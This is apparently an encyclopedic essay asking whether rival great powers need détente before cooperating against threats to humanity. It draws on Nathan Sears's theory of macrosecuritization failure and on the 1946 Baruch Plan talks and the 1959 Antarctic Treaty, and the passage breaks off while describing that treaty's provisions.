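# Does cooperation against threats to humanity require détente between rival great powers?

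## The claim that stable relations must come first

Détente is a deliberate, lasting relaxation of tension between rival powers. The word most often refers to the years from about 1969 to 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union held a series of summits and negotiated limits on their nuclear arsenals. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much rivals can achieve without détente. The disagreement matters most for dangers that would harm every side, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes its makers' control. Some hold that only great powers with stable relations will treat such a danger as a threat to all humanity and act on it together. Others think a shared danger can be reason enough for great powers to cooperate while they remain rivals.

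Today the question mainly concerns the United States and China. In 2021 Nathan Sears, the Canadian political scientist who worked out the claim in most detail, identified the United States, Russia and China as the states with the material capacity to destroy humanity, as Haydn Belfield recounts in *Nathan Sears* (2023). If détente has to come first, diplomats who want joint rules on AI should work on Taiwan and trade, and expect little on AI until those disputes ease. If it does not, waiting wastes years, and if agreements themselves improve relations, waiting also gives up one way to improve them.

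### Securitization, and humanity as the thing to protect

The debate takes its vocabulary from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars that includes Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Their central idea is securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker with some standing declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, which the theory calls the referent object. The speaker calls for extraordinary measures, and an audience accepts or refuses them. The portrayal has to persuade people, but the danger need not be as grave as the speaker claims.

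Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde compared about 150,000 traffic deaths a year in 56 countries, most of them in Europe, North America and Central Asia, with a worldwide average of 5,312 deaths a year from terrorism between 1994 and 2004. Governments deal with traffic deaths through speed limits, seat belts and insurance rules, which parliaments bargain over like any other law. But governments have gone to war against terrorism and held suspects without trial. They responded more drastically to terrorism, though it killed far fewer people, because political leaders presented it as a threat to the nation's survival and enough people agreed.

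The early theory dealt mostly with states and groups like them. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, give two reasons for that focus. Such groups easily construct one another as threats, and anyone who tries to speak for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. They added the concept of macrosecuritization for cases where the thing to be protected, the referent object, is larger than a state. It can be humanity, but it can also be a bloc or a civilization. Buzan and Wæver count the Cold War as an example because each side gathered many local conflicts under one overarching threat. So a larger referent object does not by itself bring rivals together, since "the free world" was larger than the United States but still excluded the Soviet Union as the enemy.

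They were cautious about humanity as a whole. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, quotes their judgment that people had tried to make humankind the thing to protect, first through fear of nuclear annihilation and then through environmental fears, but that this level had "rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", the level of states. They accepted that circumstances might change this, and Sears wanted to know which circumstances would.

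### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

Sears defended his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, at the University of Toronto in October 2022. He died the following March, before he could turn it into a book, so other scholars have had to develop or criticize his argument.

In Sears's definition, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to authority on a subject frames it as an existential threat to humanity and offers extraordinary action as the way to survive, but states then do too little to reduce the danger. This excludes dangers that nobody raised in these terms and dangers that states dealt with quietly for selfish reasons. The second exclusion matters here because the question about détente concerns cooperation of any kind. Two governments could sign and keep a treaty out of pure self-interest, and that would be cooperation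 without macrosecuritization.

The argument starts from the absence of a world government. No body has the authority and the means to speak for humanity and then act for it, so the decision falls to the great powers together. Inside each of them, two descriptions of the same danger compete. The humanity framing treats it as a threat to all people that requires joint restraint. The national-security framing treats it as a threat to one's own state, usually from a rival, that requires strength or advantage. In 1945, the enemy was the atomic bomb itself under the humanity framing, and anyone else who might build one under the national-security framing. The great powers can agree if the humanity framing prevails inside them, but if the national-security framing prevails, each fears the other more than the danger and puts its own power first.

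Sears then proposes three variables that decide the contest. One is the stability of the distribution of power in the international system, which is stable when no great power expects the balance among them to shift soon. These expectations matter because a government that expects a new technology to put it ahead has a reason to refuse limits on that technology, and a government that fears falling behind will suspect that limits are meant to keep it there. When no government expects to gain much in the next few years, each gives up less by accepting limits.

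The second variable is the power and interests of the domestic groups that try to persuade the state. Scientists, generals, companies and ministries compete for its attention and tend to want different things. For example, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed twenty-five texts about AI from US government bodies, technical organizations and news media. The technical organizations tended to describe AI as a danger to all of humanity, while government texts were split between naming adversaries and managing risks. Companies have their own reasons to prefer framing AI in terms of national interests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon's advice to the US government that "economic and national security interests" favor technological dynamism and open markets, and argues that officials who equate leadership in AI with national security create an almost irresistible case against regulation.

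The third is leaders' own beliefs and perceptions. *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, notes that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity at all. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded that it did, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have been. A leader who doubts the danger has little reason to give anything up to avoid it, even when international relations are calm.

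Only the first of these variables concerns relations among states. The other two are domestic, so many exceptions are possible. A convinced leader might push through an agreement when relations are unstable, and a powerful ministry might block one when they are stable. Sears says that certain conditions favor one framing or the other, which is a weaker claim than that stability is indispensable. The variables probably also affect one another. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that strategic competition makes audiences more willing to accept security arguments in one field after another, citing American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers. If that is right, a worsening rivalry strengthens hawks at home as well as upsetting the balance abroad.

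The theory also risks being circular. Sears concludes that success or failure depends mainly on whether there is consensus or rivalry among the great powers. If the evidence of consensus is that the powers reached an agreement, the theory amounts to saying that great powers agree when they agree. Avoiding this requires establishing the state of relations from other evidence, such as troop movements, summits and crises, before checking whether a treaty followed.

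Another objection is to the humanity framing itself, which Sears regards as the safer of the two. In an earlier article, he proposed the survival of humankind as a new basis for security policy. Hobson and Corry (2023) criticize that proposal in *Existential security*, arguing that the logic of security developed around sovereign states and their enemies and may not transfer cleanly to the planet. Whoever defines "humanity" and decides how to protect it gains considerable power, and the result could be a dominant state's interests "posing as humanity". A proposal that one government sincerely regards as a rescue plan can therefore look to its rival like a bid for control, and the rival will sometimes be right.

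### Three things that "stable relations" can mean

Writers on this subject use "stability" for at least three conditions. The first is a stable distribution of power, which in Sears's usage is a fact about capabilities and expectations and can exist between bitter enemies. The second is strategic relations without acute crisis, in which the rivals still arm against each other but neither leadership fears that a standoff will turn into war within days or weeks. The third is détente, which requires both governments to choose to reduce tension and keep at it for years. A thaw, which improves relations for months but leaves the rivalry in place, falls short of détente.

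During the Cold War, one of these conditions often held without the others. In the autumn of 1945 Washington and Moscow were still nominal allies and no crisis threatened war between them, but the distribution of power was highly unsettled because the United States alone had the bomb and nobody knew how long that would last. By 1983 the two countries had lived with rough nuclear parity for more than a decade, but their relations were at their worst in twenty years. Even that parity looked less secure to Moscow after President Ronald Reagan announced a missile defense program that March. An acute crisis could also break out during détente. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces, to deter Soviet intervention.

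Sears claims the first condition. He names the stability of the distribution of power as a variable and does not separately require friendly relations or even a policy of relaxation. The claim that cooperation needs détente is therefore stronger than his, although his conclusion about rivalry makes the two easy to confuse. The distinction matters for the United States and China because their governments can decide on détente but have much less say over whether the balance of power between them is about to shift, particularly when a new technology might shift it.

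### Rival answers

Lewis-Jones comes close to the view that better relations are a precondition for cooperation. In *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear deterrence rests on security *against* an adversary, and that humanity will stay at risk until the great powers move to "common security", which means security *with* would-be adversaries. He calls for restoring great-power relations as part of a new international order. This is plausible, because states that see each other as enemies read every defensive step as preparation for attack and are unlikely to accept an agreement that leaves them exposed. But he also writes that disarmament could make nuclear powers less threatening to one another and so help them build trust, which means that cooperation could improve relations as well as depend on them.

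He makes another concession that helps the opposite camp. He thinks efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states come to see them as part of their own national security. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would cause harvests to collapse, starving the citizens of the country that won the war along with everyone else. Even a leader who cares about nobody abroad therefore has a reason to prevent it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise hold that threats can be framed as matters of both national and global security, though they find that emphasizing national security often hinders coordination.

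This overlap is the basis for a second answer, that détente helps but is not necessary. Much then depends on whether a government practices linkage, making progress on one subject depend on its rival's conduct on another, or compartmentalization, keeping talks on one subject going whatever happens on others. A government that practices linkage chooses to make good relations a precondition, because every quarrel over a border or a spy plane then affects the talks. If rivals have got results while keeping talks on a common danger apart from their other disputes, then the precondition is a policy that governments can change.

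Some researchers doubt that a security framing is needed at all. *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?* compares how authoritative US presidential papers framed organized violence with how well American efforts to reduce it succeeded. The results contradict the assumption that securitization is the only realistic way to talk about existential threats, and the correlations do not support the idea that it is useful. The evidence comes from one country and cannot establish cause, but it is consistent with Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's recommendation of ordinary risk management over emergency politics for AI. If they are right, rivals might do better to handle some common dangers as routine technical work, without their leaders presenting them as matters of survival.

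A third answer is that cooperation produces détente, rather than the reverse. Negotiating on a narrow subject gives officials on both sides a working channel and practice in verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. A record of kept promises can then lead both sides to consider a larger agreement. This is hard to test because historians often date a détente by its treaties, so the same treaty can be cited as proof that good relations came first and as proof that it created them. What leaders wanted before the talks began and whether they behaved differently afterward are better evidence than dates alone.

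Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) suggest a different obstacle in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that the system of sovereign states depends on an assumption that political time has no end. A warning that humanity might perish conflicts with that assumption and, if taken seriously, calls the whole system into question. In their account, policy makers therefore "eternalize" the danger, meaning that they come to treat nuclear weapons or a warming climate as things humanity can live with indefinitely. They examine the discussions on atomic energy in the 1940s and the climate debates of 1987 to 1992. US–Soviet relations during the climate debates were the best since the Second World War. If the attempt to treat climate change as a threat to humanity failed even then, good relations are not sufficient, though they may still be necessary, which is the claim at issue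 here.

### US–Soviet relations from 1945 to 1991

Most of the historical evidence comes from the Cold War. Tensions rose and fell during that period, so a case's value as evidence can depend on the year it happened. Yet people often describe any agreement from the period as cooperation at the height of the rivalry.

| Dates | State of relations | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1947 | Wartime alliance breaks down | Disputes over Eastern Europe and Iran; Truman asks Congress to aid Greece and Turkey against communism (March 1947) |
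| 1948–1953 | Confrontation | Soviet blockade of West Berlin (June 1948 to May 1949); first Soviet atomic test (August 1949); Korean War (June 1950 to July 1953) |
| 1953–1956 | Uneven easing after Stalin's death, with a thaw in 1955 | Treaty restoring Austria's independence (May 1955); Geneva summit (July 1955); Soviet troops crush the Hungarian uprising (November 1956) |
| 1957 to mid-1959 | Renewed tension | Soviet satellite Sputnik (October 1957); Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, demands that Western troops leave West Berlin (November 1958) |
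| Autumn 1959 to May 1960 | Thaw | Khrushchev tours the United States (September 1959); Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Paris summit collapses (May 1960) |
| Mid-1960 to 1962 | Acute crises | Berlin Wall (August 1961); Cuban missile crisis (October 1962) |
| 1963 | Thaw | President John F. Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University and the agreement on a "hotline" between the capitals (both June 1963) |
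| 1964–1968 | Rivalry without a direct crisis | American escalation in Vietnam (from 1965); Glassboro summit (June 1967); Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia (August 1968) |
| 1969–1979 | Détente, which sours from the mid-1970s | Strategic arms talks open (November 1969); Moscow summit (May 1972); Helsinki Final Act (August 1975); Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (December 1979) |
| 1980–1984 | Renewed confrontation | Reagan's missile defense speech (March 1983); a Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner (September 1983); Soviet negotiators leave the missile talks in Geneva (November 1983) |
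| 1985–1991 | Lasting relaxation, then the end of the Cold War | Mikhail Gorbachev takes office (March 1985); treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles (December 1987); the Soviet Union dissolves (December 1991) |

The two long relaxations, from late 1969 to 1979 and from 1985 to 1991, cover about seventeen of the Cold War's forty-six years. A treaty signed on a random date would have had more than a one-in-three chance of falling in one of them, and counting the shorter thaws raises the odds further. A handful of treaties signed during periods of relaxation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that stable relations must come first.

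### Four questions for each case

If rivals have even once made a demanding commitment against a common danger while their relations were bad, and kept it, then stable relations are not necessary for cooperation. Deciding whether a case qualifies is harder than it sounds, but four questions help.

*What was the state of relations at proposal, signature and execution?* Years can pass between proposing an agreement and carrying it out. If an agreement was proposed in a crisis and signed in a thaw, this suggests that bad relations stopped people from finishing the work but not from thinking about the problem. A program that ran for a decade may have passed through several of the periods in the table.

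*What framing did leaders use, in public and in private?* Leaders have good reason to speak of humanity in public, so minutes, diaries and instructions to negotiators are better evidence of their motives, about which Sears's theory makes a prediction. Similar language on both sides proves little. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares how the United States, the European Union and China present AI as a security matter, finds that their rhetoric has converged while their practice has diverged. It attributes this to each system interpreting the same abstract threat through its own institutions. Chinese institutions, for example, treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development.

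How much an agreement shows about whether rivals can cooperate depends partly on what each side gained or gave up. An agreement not to do something that neither side wanted to do is a poor test. It also matters how the two sides' gains compare, because a government may reject a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more. Scholars call this a concern about relative gains.

*Did the commitment hold when relations worsened?* Signing a treaty can be easier than complying with it. Sears counted biological weapons among the dangers on which the great powers had agreed, but Belfield objected that the Soviet Union had cheated and gone on to run the largest biological weapons program in history. A treaty can also fail because a party openly withdraws, which may happen even when relations are good.

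Belfield suggested that Sears had overlooked a success, the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which are interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. The case shows how much the four answers can differ. At Glassboro in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected American arguments for limiting such defenses. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, when détente was at its strongest. Its preamble refers to the devastating consequences of nuclear war for all mankind, but the working argument in Washington was the narrower one that a defense on one side would drive the other to build more missiles. Each government gave up a nationwide defense that it did not yet know how to build. The timing of the signing fits the view that détente must come first, but the treaty then survived the confrontation of the early 1980s, despite a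 large radar near Krasnoyarsk that Moscow later admitted was a violation. The treaty ended when the United States withdrew in June 2002, when relations between Washington and Moscow were better than they had been for most of the Cold War.

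## The failure to control atomic energy, 1945–1946

The earliest case best supports the view that great powers need stable relations before they can cooperate. In June 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan to rid the world of atomic weapons. By the end of the year the talks had failed, and the wartime alliance was breaking up. In his dissertation, Sears blamed great-power rivalry, which he argued let the framing of atomic weapons as a national-security issue prevail.

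### From the first warnings to an American plan

Scientists began warning of an arms race before anyone had built a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr left Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mostly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

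In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were close, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. In the Jeffries Report, Manhattan Project scientists compared the postwar world to two machine gunners in a small room, a comparison reproduced in the teaching slides *Nuclear Policy 101* (2025).

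After Hiroshima, heads of government took up the same language. On November 15, 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that there was no defense against atomic weapons and that saving civilization required international control. Six weeks later, at a conference in Moscow, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Relations between the Soviet Union and the West were already souring when the General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946.

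The State Department gave the job of drafting an American policy to a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the writing. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 began from the premise that inspection alone could not work. If nations ran their own uranium mines and fuel plants, inspectors would have to tell plants with peaceful purposes from those being used to prepare for a bomb. The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority own all the uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country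 would seize a decisive share if the system collapsed.

The scheme had weaknesses. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope that would make it unusable in weapons, but this does not work reliably. They also did not say what would happen to the bombs the United States already had. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate, because some supporters wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the United Nations to keep them for policing.

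### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal and rewrote parts of the plan. He opened his speech to the commission on June 14, 1946, by offering the delegates a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own proposal.

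| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic industry | An international authority owns all mines and runs all dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants; private firms keep a role in mining and refining, under license | National governments, bound by a ban on atomic weapons |
| Fate of American bombs | Phased transfer of atomic facilities and materials; fate of the bombs unclear | Disposal once the control system is working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
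| Punishment of violators | No automatic sanctions | Swift and certain sanctions, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law; the Security Council veto stays |

The two governments disagreed most seriously about the order of steps. Baruch wanted the authority to begin with a survey of the world's uranium, so Moscow would have had to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs and most of its know-how. If Washington then lost interest, it could withdraw having given up little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would instead destroy their bombs first and then have to trust that no secret Soviet program existed, although one did. Washington also relied on the bomb to counter the Soviet army. American leaders were demobilizing their own forces quickly and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, according to OSTI's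 *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history.

Both sides could have gained from avoiding an arms race, but under either sequence one of them would have been weaker than its rival for months or years. This is a severe form of the relative-gains problem, because the weaker side might not have been able to recover.

The public argument centered on the veto, though other issues mattered more. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, which no voting rule could prevent or guarantee. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto on sanctions was essential, which left him little room to compromise. The demand confirmed Moscow's suspicion that Washington meant to use its majority in the United Nations against the Soviet Union.

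### Deadlock

Gromyko flatly rejected the Baruch Plan at a closed meeting on July 24 (Nuremberg Media, *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations*, 2021). That same month the American military exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from exchanging information about the industrial use of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied with the safeguards.

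By then, Zaidi and Dafoe find, the Truman administration had given up any hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They say much the same of the Soviet side. On December 30 the commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Moscow rejected a second majority report in September 1947, according to Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*.

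All sides in these negotiations used the language of common survival. Even Gromyko's draft called a violation a "crime against humanity". In a single speech, Baruch appealed to both common survival and national security, telling the delegates that they represented the peoples of the world and later that a country would need "more than words to reassure it" before giving up "any winning weapons". The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, praised his speech but then asked for "a truce to great speeches" and a close factual study of what could be done.

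### What Truman and Stalin believed

Truman's record suggests he was only half persuaded of the danger. He signed the November 1945 declaration, but at Potsdam that summer he had avoided telling Stalin plainly about the bomb, and afterward he mostly left atomic diplomacy to others. He disliked Oppenheimer from their first private meeting and later called him a "cry-baby scientist". As Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Truman would accept no agreement that eliminated American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. This condition is limited evidence of his beliefs, because a president who was terrified of atomic war might have insisted on it too.

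The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, examines archival cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". On November 7 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for lacking any provision for control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later.

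The cables show that Molotov proposed this apparent concession on the hardest issue as an answer to American criticism, and placing the inspectors under the Security Council left them subject to the Soviet veto. Holloway concludes that the two men followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, but his account agrees with what Stalin did.

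### Competing explanations

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They also warn that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. We can still ask what each explanation adds to Sears's.

The American monopoly fits his theory because it made the distribution of power so unstable. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing belief among prominent American officials that the United States could and should keep the monopoly, and a Soviet leader who was close to having his own bomb and would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. Moscow therefore saw a proposal to freeze the situation as unequal, while officials in Washington thought it reckless to disarm at once. Hostility made this worse, but the monopoly would have caused trouble even without it.

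Soviet determination to have the bomb is harder to separate from rivalry. Stalin ordered a crash program to build one within weeks of Hiroshima, presumably because he did not want to face an atomic-armed America without a bomb of his own. If Gromyko was right, the differences between the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan hardly mattered. Soviet officials showed cautious interest in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Summerscales notes, but this committed them to nothing, and either plan would have required Stalin to stop the bomb program.

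Inspection was a separate obstacle. In 1946 nobody had satellites or a seismic network able to detect a distant test, so checking on a closed country meant sending foreigners into it. Stalin's government regarded foreigners who gathered information as spies, and some inspectors would have been. If inspection was an obstacle, agreements should become easier as remote monitoring improves, even between governments that still distrust each other. The view that cooperation requires détente does not predict this, and the later treaties offer a chance to check it.

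The remaining explanation is that people disagreed about how grave the danger was. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, develops it furthest in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He accepts much of Sears's framework but puts more weight on this disagreement. Many scientists and some politicians thought the bomb called for international control or even world government, while others saw a powerful new weapon. Rendall relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. By the time most people recognized how dangerous nuclear weapons were, governments had organized their armed forces and alliances around them, which made the weapons hard to give up. The arsenals grew fast enough to make this plausible. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the world had fewer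 than twenty atomic bombs in 1947, more than a hundred nuclear weapons in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

The second half of Rendall's argument is about why states kept their nuclear weapons. Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major war rarer but far more destructive if it comes. In any one year the chance of catastrophe may be small, so each generation enjoys most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to later ones. Rendall (2007) had already called this exploitative in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*. A politician with a few years in office has little reason to give up the protection, and the same is true of each successor until deterrence fails.

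The rivalry arguably caused some of the disagreement about the danger. A leader who wants a weapon, as Stalin did, has a motive to doubt that it threatens humanity. But even friendly governments could reasonably have disagreed in 1946. A dozen or so atomic bombs could destroy cities but not end civilization, and the scientists were asking governments to give up a real advantage to prevent an arms race that had barely started.

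Florian Rabitz, of Vilnius University, reaches a similar conclusion without using hostility as an explanation. Rabitz proposes that uncertainty and unequal capabilities prevent strong international rules while a technology is new. Those obstacles ease with time, but by then lock-in has narrowed what governments can change. If Rabitz is right, atomic energy was hard to control in 1946 partly because it was new.

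### Would better relations have been enough?

Better relations would certainly have helped. A Soviet government that expected no attack could have accepted a temporary American advantage, and foreign inspectors would have alarmed it less. Oppenheimer saw Soviet non-cooperation as an essential part of why control failed, but he also faulted Washington for working through United Nations forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level.

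But relations had been better in 1944, when Bohr made his proposal. The three governments were fighting Germany together and were on closer terms than they would be again for four decades. Roosevelt and Churchill still kept the project secret from Stalin, whose spies were stealing its results. Cooperation against one enormous common danger, Nazi Germany, did not carry over to the next. The alliance was one of convenience, though, so its failure here does not prove that a deep and lasting détente would have failed too.

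Britain is a useful comparison because it had close relations with the United States. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project as junior partners. The Atomic Energy Act shut out their government along with all others, and Britain revived its own program and tested a bomb in October 1952. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also influenced Britain's decision. Still, close relations with Washington were not enough to get Congress to share the technology or to keep Britain from building a bomb.

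## The Antarctic Treaty, 1959

On December 1, 1959, thirteen years after the talks on the Baruch Plan failed, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other governments agreed to keep Antarctica free of military bases and weapons tests, and to let one another's inspectors into any station on the continent. In 1993 the Christian Science Monitor's *Treaty Supports International Cooperation* said that governments had negotiated and ratified the treaty "in the middle of the cold war". That describes the period fairly, but relations between Washington and Moscow changed several times between the first American invitation and the last ratification.

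### Rival claims and a scientific truce

By the 1940s Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed parts of Antarctica. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in February 1952 Argentine soldiers fired machine guns over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing and recognized nobody else's claim, but each reserved the right to make its own later. As Griffiths recounts in *A miracle of politics and science* (2009), the United States proposed in 1948 to run the continent jointly with the seven claimants, which would have kept the Soviet Union out. The claimants would not give up sovereignty. Chile suggested suspending the claims instead, and this idea later became the core of the treaty.

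The International Geophysical Year, a research program involving scientists from sixty-six countries, then brought the Soviet Union to Antarctica. It ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve of the countries worked in Antarctica, on the understanding that their scientists could build stations anywhere, regardless of who claimed the land. The Soviet Union soon had five bases, all in the sector that Australia claimed. Dodds (2010), in *The 1959 Antarctic Treaty*, points out that this truce over claims worked partly because governments had committed to it for only eighteen months, although many accounts treat the scientists' success as the cause of the treaty.

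National Security Council (1958) minutes for March 6 record an argument about what should follow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to exclude the Soviet Union from any joint administration and to claim territory for the United States as soon as possible. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had initially agreed but now saw no way to remove the Soviets without force. Donald Quarles, speaking for the Defense Department, said everyone would like to exclude them but agreed it was impossible. He also doubted that Moscow would accept the American terms, and if it refused, the Chiefs had little to fear from the offer. President Dwight Eisenhower foresaw a "tough inspection problem" if the plan succeeded.

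That May, Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate.

### Sixty meetings in a changing climate

Delegates met in secret in Washington about sixty times between June 1958 and October 1959. For most of the first year, the Soviet delegates refused to let the treaty deal with territorial claims, which they wanted to leave to a separate conference. Alan Neidle, the American delegation's young lawyer, recalled in *Interview of Alan F. Neidle by Brian Shoemaker* (2007) that some people in the State Department wanted to give up.

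| Date | Step toward the treaty | US–Soviet relations |
|---|---|---|
| July 1957 to December 1958 | International Geophysical Year | Tension after Sputnik (October 1957) |
| May 1958 | Eisenhower's invitation | Tension continues |
| June 1958 to early 1959 | Preparatory meetings stall over claims | Khrushchev gives Western troops six months to leave West Berlin (November 1958) |
| March to May 1959 | Moscow accepts frozen claims and unlimited numbers of inspectors | Berlin dispute unresolved, but both sides agree to talks between foreign ministers |
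| October 15 to December 1, 1959 | Conference and signature | Thaw after Khrushchev's American tour (September) |
| August and November 1960 | The United States and then the Soviet Union ratify | Rupture over the U-2 spy plane (May 1960) |
| June 23, 1961 | Last ratifications; the treaty takes effect | Khrushchev renews his Berlin demands at the Vienna summit (June 1961) |

The deadlock broke in the spring of 1959. In March the Australian foreign minister, Richard Casey, met a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Nikolai Firubin, at a conference in Broadbeach, Queensland. They met mainly to discuss reopening their embassies, which had closed in 1954 over a spy scandal, but Casey also argued for freezing the claims and followed up with a letter. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations* credits him with changing the Soviet position, which had visibly softened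 by the end of April.

On May 11 the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, hosted Paul Daniels, the chief American negotiator in the preparatory talks, for lunch. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), Menshikov wanted to settle all differences between the two countries before the conference. Two days later the twelve governments agreed to hold it in October. After two more meetings that week, Daniels thought that Washington and Moscow still disagreed only about which other countries could join the treaty and how to settle disputes.

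Khrushchev's American tour cannot explain the Soviet concession, since Eisenhower did not announce the visit until August. But relations were not at their worst that spring. Khrushchev had let his Berlin deadline slip in March, and talks between the foreign ministers opened in Geneva on the day of Menshikov's lunch. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) had predicted that Moscow would decide about Antarctica according to its aims in other East–West negotiations. It suggested that Moscow might refuse at first, then give way to look reasonable. If the estimate was right, the concession was an early sign that Khrushchev wanted a thaw. Casey's persuasion may also have played a part, and the Western documents cannot show which mattered more.

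By the time the conference opened, the thaw was obvious. TIME reported that "the international climate had seldom seemed so warm". Beck reports in *Fifty years on* that Vasili Kuznetsov, who led the Soviet delegation, attributed the conference's success partly to "favourable conditions". Beck thinks it fortunate that the governments signed five months before the U-2 affair, and Griffiths calls the period a "brief interglacial in the Cold War". It is hard to imagine the American and Soviet governments signing a treaty in Washington in June 1960. But they had settled most of their differences before the thaw, and at the conference the claimants caused much of the trouble. Dodds describes delegates threatening to walk out and names Argentina, Australia, Chile and France as the most dogmatic about sovereignty.

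US–Soviet relations were much worse by the time the treaty came up for ratification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearing on June 14, 1960, a month after the Paris summit collapsed. Several witnesses called the treaty a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union, and Senator Clair Engle urged the government to claim 80 percent of the continent instead, according to *Antarctic Treaty* (1960) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. The United States still ratified the treaty on August 18, while a Moscow court was trying the pilot of the U-2. The Soviet Union followed in November. Argentina, Australia and Chile came last, in June 1961. Argentina's delay had little to do with US–Soviet relations. Its government had struggled to convince critics that it was not giving territory away.

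### How the treaty works

The United Nations published the text as *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961). It applies south of 60 degrees south latitude but does not affect rights on the high seas there. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests, but governments may use soldiers and military equipment for research and other peaceful work. The United States insisted on this exception because its navy carried its scientists and their supplies.

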